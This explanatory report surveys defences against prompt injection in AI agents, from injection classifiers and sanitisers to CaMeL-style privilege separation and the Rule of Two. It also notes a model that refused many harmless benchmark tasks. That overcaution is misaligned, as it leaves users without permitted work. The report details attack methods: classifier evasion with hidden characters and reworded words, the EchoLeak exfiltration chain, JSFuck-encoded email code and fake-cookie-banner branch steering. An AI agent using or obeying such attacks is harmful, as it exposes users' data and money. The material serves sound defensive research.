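Encoded text raises similar problems. A program can look for stretches of base64, decode them and check the result, repeating this in case an attacker has encoded the text twice. But ordinary words such as "invoices" are also valid base64 and decode to nonsense, so the program needs a rule for deciding which results to keep. It also has no decoder for a code that the attacker makes up and explains in the email.

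### How injection classifiers work

Most injection classifiers are small language models. Developers start with a model that can already represent the meaning of a text, often one based on Google's BERT, and train it on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. The classifier scores each new text, and the filter flags any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters, so it can check every tool result without much delay.

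Its successor, PromptGuard 2, detects explicit jailbreak techniques, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions or text that imitates a system's internal formatting. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes PromptGuard 2, notes that these attacks tend to repeat the same patterns more than attacks that redirect an agent to a new goal. The hostile email about the login code could work without the usual phrases.

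Hackett and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can evade such classifiers, using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They first applied the twelve character alterations, then eight methods that change words or spellings. In these eight methods, the attacker ranks the words by how much each affects the classifier's score, for instance by removing them one at a time, then replaces or misspells the most important words until the label changes. The table shows the average share of altered prompt injections that each classifier labelled as harmless.

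| Classifier | Character alterations | Changes to ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20.3% | 67.9% |

No classifier did well against both kinds of attack. Prompt Guard caught nearly all the reworded attacks but missed most of those with altered characters, while the second version of Protect AI's classifier was weaker against the reworded ones.

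Character cleaning would help with the first column. The two most effective alterations were hiding text in variation selectors, which evaded the classifiers every time, and in tag characters, which did so 90 per cent of the time. Code can delete both kinds of character, but it can't reliably undo the replacement of letters with digits, which worked 81 per cent of the time.

The word-ranking attack is easiest when attackers can see the classifier's score. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so the researchers ranked the words with Protect AI's open classifier and used that ranking to attack Prompt Shield. Evasion rose for seven of the eight methods, by up to 10 percentage points. Keeping scores secret is therefore only a partial defence if attackers can download a similar classifier.

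These rates measure evasion, not successful attacks on an agent. An upside-down instruction may get past the filter but be unreadable to the model behind it. The rates also include any texts that the filter would have missed even if they hadn't been altered. The researchers told the vendors about the techniques between February 2024 and April 2025, so newer versions of the filters may do better.

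### Using the model's internal states

A separate classifier may fail to read text that the agent's model can read. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, avoid this by using the agent's own model as the detector. Their system, AEGIS, records the internal vectors that the model produces for known instructions and for ordinary information. It then calculates the direction that best separates the two:

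*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ)

*μ*ᵢ is the average vector for instructions, *μ*ₖ is the average for information, and Σ measures how instructions vary. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in wording alone, such as "summarise" and "TL;DR". The further a text's vector points along *w*, the more the text resembles an instruction.

AEGIS repeats this at several layers of the network and flags a text only if enough layers agree. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless texts, and a flag needs half the votes. If the layers' errors were independent, the false-alarm rate with *L* layers would be at most

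exp(−2*L*(0.5 − 0.1)²)

With 20 layers, the calculated rate is 0.17 per cent, but this assumes that the layers are independent, when each works on the output of the one before. The actual rate has to be measured in tests, and the researchers report less than 1 per cent on tasks such as summarising and spam detection. They had access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model over the internet usually lacks. An instruction detector may also have trouble with a README, because the user wants the agent to follow some of its instructions.

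### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

Malicious documents are rare in most workplaces, so most of a filter's flags can be wrong, as with model judges. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The filter would flag 95 malicious documents and 9,999 harmless ones.

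| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter raises 10,094 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is correct. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person 168 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct.

An agent also reads several documents in one task. If the filter stops the agent whenever it flags a document, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per document will stop about 10 per cent of tasks that involve ten documents, and a rate of 7 per cent will stop about half of them.

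Tests on agents show losses of this size. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that a trained detector reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by a GPT-4o-based agent from 83.0 to 41.5 per cent when there was no attack. On τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, the detector stopped every attack, but task success fell from 51.7 to 6.9 per cent. VeriGrey's test of a detector found a drop similar to the one on AgentDojo.

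### Deleting the suspect passage

A sanitiser can make false alarms less harmful, because the agent still receives the rest of the document. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents SONAR, a system meant to remove injected instructions while keeping as much useful text as possible. SONAR looks for a suspicious sentence, then deletes it along with any suspicious sentences next to it.

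PromptArmor, a well-known sanitiser, uses a language model to find injected instructions. According to *MetaPI* (2026), the model examines each tool result and quotes any passage it considers an injection. The software then finds and deletes that passage, using approximate matching to allow for small errors in the quotation. The tool call itself goes ahead.

PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo is 0.47 per cent. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested it on models that write and answer questions about a document. With PromptArmor in place, the models followed the injected instructions 66.3 per cent of the time, averaged over 17 types of injection and six models. A keyword filter and a trained classifier both did better. PromptArmor kept 98.4 per cent of the clean text, so its main fault was leaving injections in place. The setting was different from AgentDojo's, and the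 gap suggests that a low attack success rate on one set of attacks is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

### The tool-output firewall

Bhagwatkar and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each tool result instead of deleting a quoted passage. They call the system a firewall because it sits between the agent and its tools. It has two parts, which they tested separately and together:

1. The agent writes a tool call.
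2. A "minimiser" removes private information from the call's arguments if the user's task doesn't require it.
3. Ordinary code runs the tool.
4. A "sanitiser" receives the user's task and the tool's result, and writes a new version of the result without the injection.
5. The agent reads only the new version.

*No More, No Less* (2026) reuses the sanitiser in its own tests and prints the sanitiser's instructions. They tell the model to remove any injected instruction to do something unrelated to the user's task, keep personal information and the original format, and explain what it removed. An attacker can try to mislead this model too, but it has no tools, so a successful attack at this point can only change what the agent reads.

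With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the sanitiser gave these results. Attack success is counted per attempt, and task success is without an attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: sanitiser | Task success: no defence | Task success: sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
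| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but 16.3 per cent of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded. The researchers attribute these successes to the benchmark, because some of its hostile tools return text that looks harmless.

Without an attack, the sanitiser lowered task success on AgentDojo by about nine points, although the margins of error are five to six points on each figure. Under attack, it raised task success from 50.0 to 69.2 per cent. Adding the minimiser did not improve security further, since attack success was already zero, and it reduced task success without an attack to 58.4 per cent. The minimiser often removed details that the tools needed.

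To explain the nine-point loss, the researchers examined the nine tasks that failed more often with the sanitiser in at least two of three runs. In two of them, the sanitiser had deleted something the agent needed. The researchers attributed the other seven to mistakes by the agent, because the necessary information was still there. The rewriting may still have contributed to some of these mistakes, for instance by making information harder to find. The researchers also report no false positives from the sanitiser, which is hard to reconcile with the two harmful deletions.

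### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the near-perfect scores as a reason to examine the benchmarks. They found two faults in AgentDojo that make agents under attack look less capable than they are:

- **Missing information.** Some injections overwrite text that the user's task depends on. In one case, the hostile text replaces the items and amounts on a bill that the agent has to pay, so no agent could complete the task.
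- **Rigid scoring.** One task is to send a colleague a summary of an article. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so it fails an agent that sends the right summary and also something else.

Correcting such faults in AgentDojo raised GPT-4o's task success under one of the benchmark's attacks, with no defence, from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent. A defence may therefore appear to restore fewer tasks on the corrected version, because the faults, rather than the attack, caused some of the original failures.

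Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a hostile tool, but it adds hostile tools to the set for each step even when the agent did not select them. When the researchers let the agent choose from all the tools, including the hostile ones, attack success fell from 73.6 to 9.3 per cent with no defence. The benchmark also measures task success only by whether the agent called certain tools, so one model got a perfect score by calling every tool at each step.

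InjecAgent doesn't measure task success, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score. Its attacks are also weak. The "enhanced" versions succeeded in 3.8 per cent of attempts against the undefended agent, less often than the basic ones, probably because they look more obviously malicious. The researchers recommend against using scores from InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench to evaluate security.

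Even a corrected benchmark is too easy if its injections are easy to recognise, and many standard injections contain fixed tags or familiar phrases. The researchers therefore wrote seven templates that present the attacker's instruction as routine information about the data, sometimes next to an obvious fake injection as a decoy. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, these templates succeeded in a further 64.0 per cent of cases against PromptArmor and 12.5 per cent against the sanitiser. Attacks tuned against the sanitiser raised the total success rate against it to 30.0 per cent.

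### Sanitising only before a risky action

The firewall rewrites every tool result, although most contain no attack. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this adds delay and damages harmless text for little benefit. Its system sanitises text only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, and a piece of outside text seems to be the main reason for the action.

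To measure the influence of a piece of text *X* on a proposed tool call *Y*, CausalArmor removes *X* from the context *C* and calculates how much less likely the call becomes:

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

It does this for the user's request and for each tool result. Suppose the email assistant proposes one of two calls after reading a message, with these made-up probabilities:

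| Proposed call | Full context | Without the request | Without the message | Δ(request) | Δ(message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a note to the accountant, as the user asked | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Forward the login code to an outsider | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.2 |

CausalArmor lets the first call run because the user's request explains it, but intervenes in the second because the message explains that one. A language model rewrites the message, using the user's request and a description of the proposed tool as context. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's written reasoning from that point on, because the agent might otherwise read its earlier plan to forward the code and carry it out. The agent then chooses again. To save time, a smaller model calculates the probabilities, and it can process all the shortened contexts at once.

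On AgentDojo and DoomArena, another agent benchmark, Kim and colleagues report attack success near zero, with task success and speed close to those of an undefended agent. They also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a run:

*T* × *M* × exp(−(*β* + *γ*))

*T* is the number of steps, *M* is the number of possible malicious actions, *β* measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without the hostile text, and *γ* measures how strongly the sanitised text also favours that action. With ten steps, five malicious actions and *β* + *γ* equal to 10, the limit is 0.23 per cent. If the sum is only 3, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The derivation assumes that *γ* is positive, meaning that the sanitiser has already removed the attacker's advantage, so it can't show that sanitising works.

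The approach also has trouble when the user's task depends on outside text. An emailed invoice from Harlow Print strongly influences the payment whether or not the invoice is genuine. CausalArmor may pass a false invoice to the sanitiser, but the sanitiser may leave in a wrong account number because it is not an instruction.

### Combining removal with a check on the destination

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies less on its sanitiser, which uses fixed rules and no model. The sanitiser removes fake turns of conversation, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank details have changed. Before the agent acts, ordinary code checks where the action would send data or money. The code accepts an address if the user named it, or if a tool returned it in a dedicated field such as the sender of an email. It normally refuses an address that appears only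 in the body of a message.

This would block some legitimate tasks, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes, so a model reviews some of the refusals. The software never sends the model a refusal if the destination came from text that the sanitiser removed. Without that restriction, the model approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

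The researchers tested the system on three models in AgentDojo's four environments. The benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target, but one of the sanitiser's rules matches that attack's template, so the result is weak evidence about other wordings. The destination check is more likely to work against other wordings, because rewording an email doesn't move an address from its body into a dedicated field. However, an attacker who writes from their own address controls the sender field and might get a reply that contains private data. Machine-written injections succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on average, though nobody had tuned them against the system.

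The sanitisers differ mainly in how they select the text to remove. DataFilter removes content it classifies as potentially malicious, according to *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated attacks. Chen, Yin and colleagues describe PISanitizer as a filter that works on individual tokens.

| Sanitiser | How it selects the text | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A language model quotes the injection | On every tool result |
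| DataFilter | It classifies content as potentially malicious | Before the model reads the data |
| PISanitizer | It filters individual tokens | On every input |
| The firewall's sanitiser | A language model compares the text with the user's task | On every tool result |
| CausalArmor | It measures which text caused a risky action | Only when outside text outweighs the request |
| SPILLWAY | Fixed rules match the text | On every tool result, with a later check on destinations |

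Their published success rates come from tests on different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For an agent that sends messages or money, SPILLWAY has the clearest advantage because its protection doesn't depend on recognising every injection. CausalArmor seems better suited to long tasks in which attacks are rare, since it leaves most documents unchanged.

### EchoLeak: a classifier as the first of several barriers

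Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats. In 2025, the security researchers of Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (2025) gives the flaw's catalogue number as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each barrier:

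1. **The injection classifier.** The attackers phrased the instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email, and never mentioned an AI. The classifier let the email through.
2. **Retrieval.** Copilot reads an email only if it seems relevant to the user's question. The attackers filled theirs with sections on common topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each.
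3. **Link removal.** The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address. Copilot deletes outside links from its answers, but the rule missed one of the standard ways of writing a link.
4. **The browser's list of allowed sites.** The attackers made the link an image, which a browser loads without a click. The list blocked their own server but allowed a Microsoft Teams address that fetches other pages on request, and this passed the data on.

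The user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and says that it affected no customers.

The link rule failed because it did not cover every form of the input, and the list of sites failed because it included a service that relays requests to other sites. Programmers have known about both kinds of flaw for decades and can correct them in code. The classifier's error is harder to correct because office emails normally contain instructions for the recipient. Ravia considers attacks written as such instructions very difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and points out that good collections of real injections for training are scarce. Aim Labs was developing its own protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Even so, the attack shows that an injection can get past a classifier in a major product without altered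 characters or automated search.

### Manus: a warning after the code had run

The Manus case, from October 2026, shows that a check's timing matters as well as its accuracy. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain text. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already started to follow the instruction when a security mechanism stopped it.

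They then tried disguising the instruction, first with base64 and other methods, and finally with JSFuck, which writes JavaScript programs using only a few different characters. Manus ran the program on the server, apparently while trying to decode the email to display its contents. It warned the user only afterwards. The program was a harmless test, and according to Salt Labs the attack no longer works.

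Character cleaning would not have helped, because JSFuck consists of ordinary brackets and punctuation. Decoding the text before checking it would have been risky, because people usually find out what a JSFuck program does by running it, whereas Base64 can be decoded without running anything. A filter that ran the program outside a sandbox would have the same flaw as the agent.

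## How can an agent be protected when its input cannot be cleaned?

The EchoLeak attack got past a classifier with ordinary office English, and a sanitiser that looks for instructions will miss a false account number in an invoice. Developers can instead assume that hostile text will reach the model and limit what that text can make the agent do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Agents built this way can do less than unrestricted agents.

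### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, so that the privileged model sees only the name.

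Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest message, which is the attacker's note about an invoice and a login code:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model writes a call that fetches the latest email and stores it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
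5. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
6. The privileged model writes an instruction to display $VAR2, and the controller displays it.

The attacker's paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search the mailbox or send anything. That model can still produce a false summary. If its input also includes private data, it can put that data into a link or an image address, as in the EchoLeak attack, so the controller has to block links and images that point to unapproved sites. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

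Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a further weakness in 2025. Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward the Harlow Print invoice to an accountant whose new address is in her last email. The quarantined model has to find that address. If an attacker has sent an email in the accountant's name, the model returns the attacker's address, and the controller carries out the correct steps but sends the invoice to the attacker.

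### CaMeL: a fixed program and a record of origins

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to deal with this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before either model reads any email. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

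```
invoice = find_email("latest invoice from Harlow Print")
note = find_email("latest email from my accountant")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new address", note)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It attaches tags to every value that record where the value came from and who may read it, and it passes these tags on to anything derived from the value. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the security policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions. With the forged email in the mailbox, the run goes as follows:

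| Step | Result | Recorded origin | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | The real invoice | Harlow Print's email | Searching is always allowed |
| Find the accountant's email | The forged email | An outside sender | Searching is always allowed |
| Extract the address | The attacker's address | The forged email | The quarantined model has no tools |
| Send the invoice | Nothing sent yet | | The recipient is not a known contact, so the interpreter asks the user |

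The attack on the login code fails even without a policy, because no line of the program searches for one. The program fixes which tools can run and in what order, so hostile text can't add a step. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. SPILLWAY also checks where a destination came from, but CaMeL records the origin of every value in the program.

### Answers that cannot contain an instruction

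In CaMeL, the privileged model never reads the quarantined model's answers, so it can't change its plan in response to them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the privileged model read an answer if it has one of four narrow types: a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or one item from a fixed list. A date can be passed as three whole numbers, but free text is not allowed.

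One of the test agents buys products online and must consider reviews written by strangers. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A review that contains an instruction to buy something else can change only those numbers. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs, so for a given product page a developer could test the agent's response to every possible answer about a review, which would be impossible with free text.

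This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, because the developer decides in advance what kind of value may arrive, and code can check each value. The guarantee is still weaker, because a database only compares the value with its records, while the privileged model reads it and may act differently as a result.

The types also need size limits. Jacob and colleagues restrict the length of lists because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence. A single number with no upper limit could do the same. At three digits per character, a 240-digit number can encode 80 characters. The privileged model would probably not decode it, but limiting the number's range removes the possibility.

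Jacob and colleagues also built an agent that schedules meetings and one that fixes bugs. The bug-fixing agent receives details such as the file name, line number and type of bug instead of the report's text. Attack success fell to zero in all three case studies, but the researchers did not count false content as an attack. A dishonest review can earn a 10 without containing any instruction, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong line.

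How much a type protects an agent depends on which harmful values it still allows, and the same is true of checks on a tool call's arguments. The false invoice from Harlow Print would still work if the type were "account number", but if it were "one of the user's approved payees", the attacker could at worst redirect the money to another approved payee.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways of building a restricted agent, including Willison's and CaMeL's:

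| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | The answer for its own document |
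| Dual model | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values, and which of the planned branches runs |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The query that the model has already made from the request |

Context minimisation is a defence against users who attack the agent themselves, for example by trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the customer's request into a search for current offers, then removes the request from its context before writing the answer.

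Map-reduce suits the recruitment company with the hidden line in a CV. A separate model call reads each CV and returns a fixed set of details, such as years of experience and whether the applicant has a degree. The hidden line can improve the details returned for that applicant but can't worsen anyone else's, and applicants could already improve their ranking by lying.

A fixed plan is stricter than the tool filter that did best against VeriGrey, because it fixes the sequence of calls as well as the set of tools. It can still fail if the tools are too powerful. If the plan lets an assistant search for files and move them, a hostile file could cause the assistant to find confidential documents and put them on a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns and giving the agent narrower tools. Their ten case studies propose designs but include no experiments.

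### What the restrictions cost in 2026

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others and found that such a system can be vulnerable even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In one test with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The main agent got the data from a database agent, then included the summary in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planning model read an injection that an attacker had put in the database. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

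Multi-CaMeL splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instruction, and the interpreter is meant to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The named values serve the same purpose as the placeholder in a parameterised query.

To test both versions, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a main agent. In the table, task success is measured without an attack, and attack success is the share of the 949 attempts that succeeded for each model and design.

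| Model | Task success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
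| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, either version of CaMeL reduced its success rate only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL as modest. That is accurate for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost another 13 to 16 points after already losing more than 30. Newer models lose less performance under the restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 81.2 to 48.2 per cent.

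Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had read anything. An ordinary agent can respond to an unexpected result with another tool call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the main agent's program continued without detecting the substitution. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see.

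The experiments ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, so they measured how well a fixed program stops added actions, but not how well the policies stop a changed address or how many more tasks they would block.

The researchers did not report CaMeL's running costs, but it doesn't necessarily need more computation, since one planning step can cover a whole task. As Willison points out, the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner. It could also run on the user's own computer, so the planner's provider would never receive the emails.

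CaMeL's record of origins also has a gap, identified in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the accountant, then changes it to the user's manager if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the recipient stays the accountant and the interpreter still records it as trusted, even though the email determined the choice. Multi-CaMeL has this gap too because it uses the same interpreter.

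### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks through websites has more trouble with a fixed plan, because it can't predict what will be on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner write a branch for each likely situation. Before clicking, the program gets a description of the screen from a quarantined model and checks a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible. These programs contain about 40 branches and 40 tool calls, compared with an average of 4 branches and 5 tool calls in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo.

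On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance under the design. Some small open models improved, by up to 19 per cent. The reported scores count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, so they are higher than a user would get from a single attempt.

An attacker can still influence which branch runs, which the researchers call branch steering. Since many plans begin by dismissing a cookie banner, the researchers made an advertisement that imitated one, and clicking it took the agent to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this because the same click action can close a banner or delete a file. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but they also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both checks.

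Branches can't help when the untrusted text contains the plan, such as a README that tells a coding agent how to install a project. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent would then lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

### The Rule of Two and reduced privileges

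Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that developers can apply to an existing agent. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Stealing the login code requires all three properties, so removing any one of them from the email assistant would stop the attack. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test mailbox with no real data, or send email only to approved recipients. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta recommends human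 approval or another reliable check.

The rule reduces the worst harms but doesn't prevent every attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel warns that researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the properties. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything could still show the user a false account number, and the user might send money to it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answer.

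Another approach is to limit the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it has read. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents normally keep full access to every tool and all data, even when an attacker may be controlling them. With limited privileges, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could, such as send the user another email. If it had instead read a colleague's message, it could also open the calendar that the colleague already shares. If it had read both, it would have only the permissions that the two senders have in common.

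This rule would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the compiler would have had only the user's permissions when it opened the file the user named. But the rule depends on knowing who wrote a text, and an email's sender address can be forged. The rule also blocks useful work. Harlow Print has no right to forward messages from the user's mailbox, so after reading Harlow Print's invoice the assistant couldn't send it to the accountant, even though the user had asked. The developer could solve this by having a quarantined model read the invoice and return only typed values to a model that keeps the user's privileges.

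### Asking the user

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on the user when code can't decide whether an action is safe. Willison expects people to get used to clicking "OK" as fast as possible. If an assistant makes 40 approval requests a day and one in 2,000 is hostile, the user will see a hostile request about every 50 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones.

Even careful users can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email draft that contains private data in invisible characters. A draft is even harder to check when the assistant reads it aloud. A hijacked coding agent could also write code that depends on a malicious package instead of asking to install it. The user might then install the package when the program fails to run.

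A record of where each value came from could make approval requests rarer and easier to judge. The interpreter needs to request approval only when a value from an untrusted source reaches an action that matters, and it can show the user that source. "This address comes from a sender who is not in your contacts" is more useful than "Send this email?" But the false invoice could still get through, because the user already expects a bill from Harlow Print and may approve the new account number.

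Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Overly strict policies make the assistant constantly ask the user for approval, but loosening them too far lets attacks through. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

The main argument for accepting the loss is that these restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack. Willison argues that catching 99 per cent of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. However persuasive an email is, it cannot add an action to a fixed program. The loss may also be small for agents with a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant rarely needs to choose its actions based on what it reads, although a request to "deal with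 Daniel's email" is an exception.

However, GPT-5.5, which had the highest task success under multi-CaMeL on AgentDojo, also had the least to gain from it. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so a developer who added it would lose 13 to 21 points of task success for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

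Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attacks would succeed without it. For a rough calculation, suppose that a completed task is worth £2, a successful attack costs £5,000, 1 per cent of tasks contain an attack, and CaMeL stops every attack. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL would cost about 81p per task in lost work and prevent about £18 in losses, so it is clearly worthwhile. With GPT-5.5, it would cost about 27p per task and would pay for itself only if more than 0.54 per cent of attacks would otherwise succeed. The benchmark's stock attacks succeeded in none of 949 attempts, which suggests that their success rate is below that threshold. If an attacker wrote better attacks for GPT-5.5, only about one in 187 would need to succeed for CaMeL to be worth its cost.

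## How much does a passed test prove against an attacker who adapts?

None of the 949 stock attacks in the CaMeL tests succeeded against GPT-5.5. This result puts an upper limit on how often such attacks work, but not on how often an attacker would succeed with texts written for that model. Several defences have stopped nearly every stock attack and then failed against people who knew what they were attacking.

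### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to hijack the email assistant and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The tester can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. After *n* clean attempts, the highest rate that remains possible is

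*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, or about 1 per cent for 300 attempts. By the formula for repeated runs, an attacker who succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

| Clean attempts | Highest success rate still possible | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
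| 949 | 0.32% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

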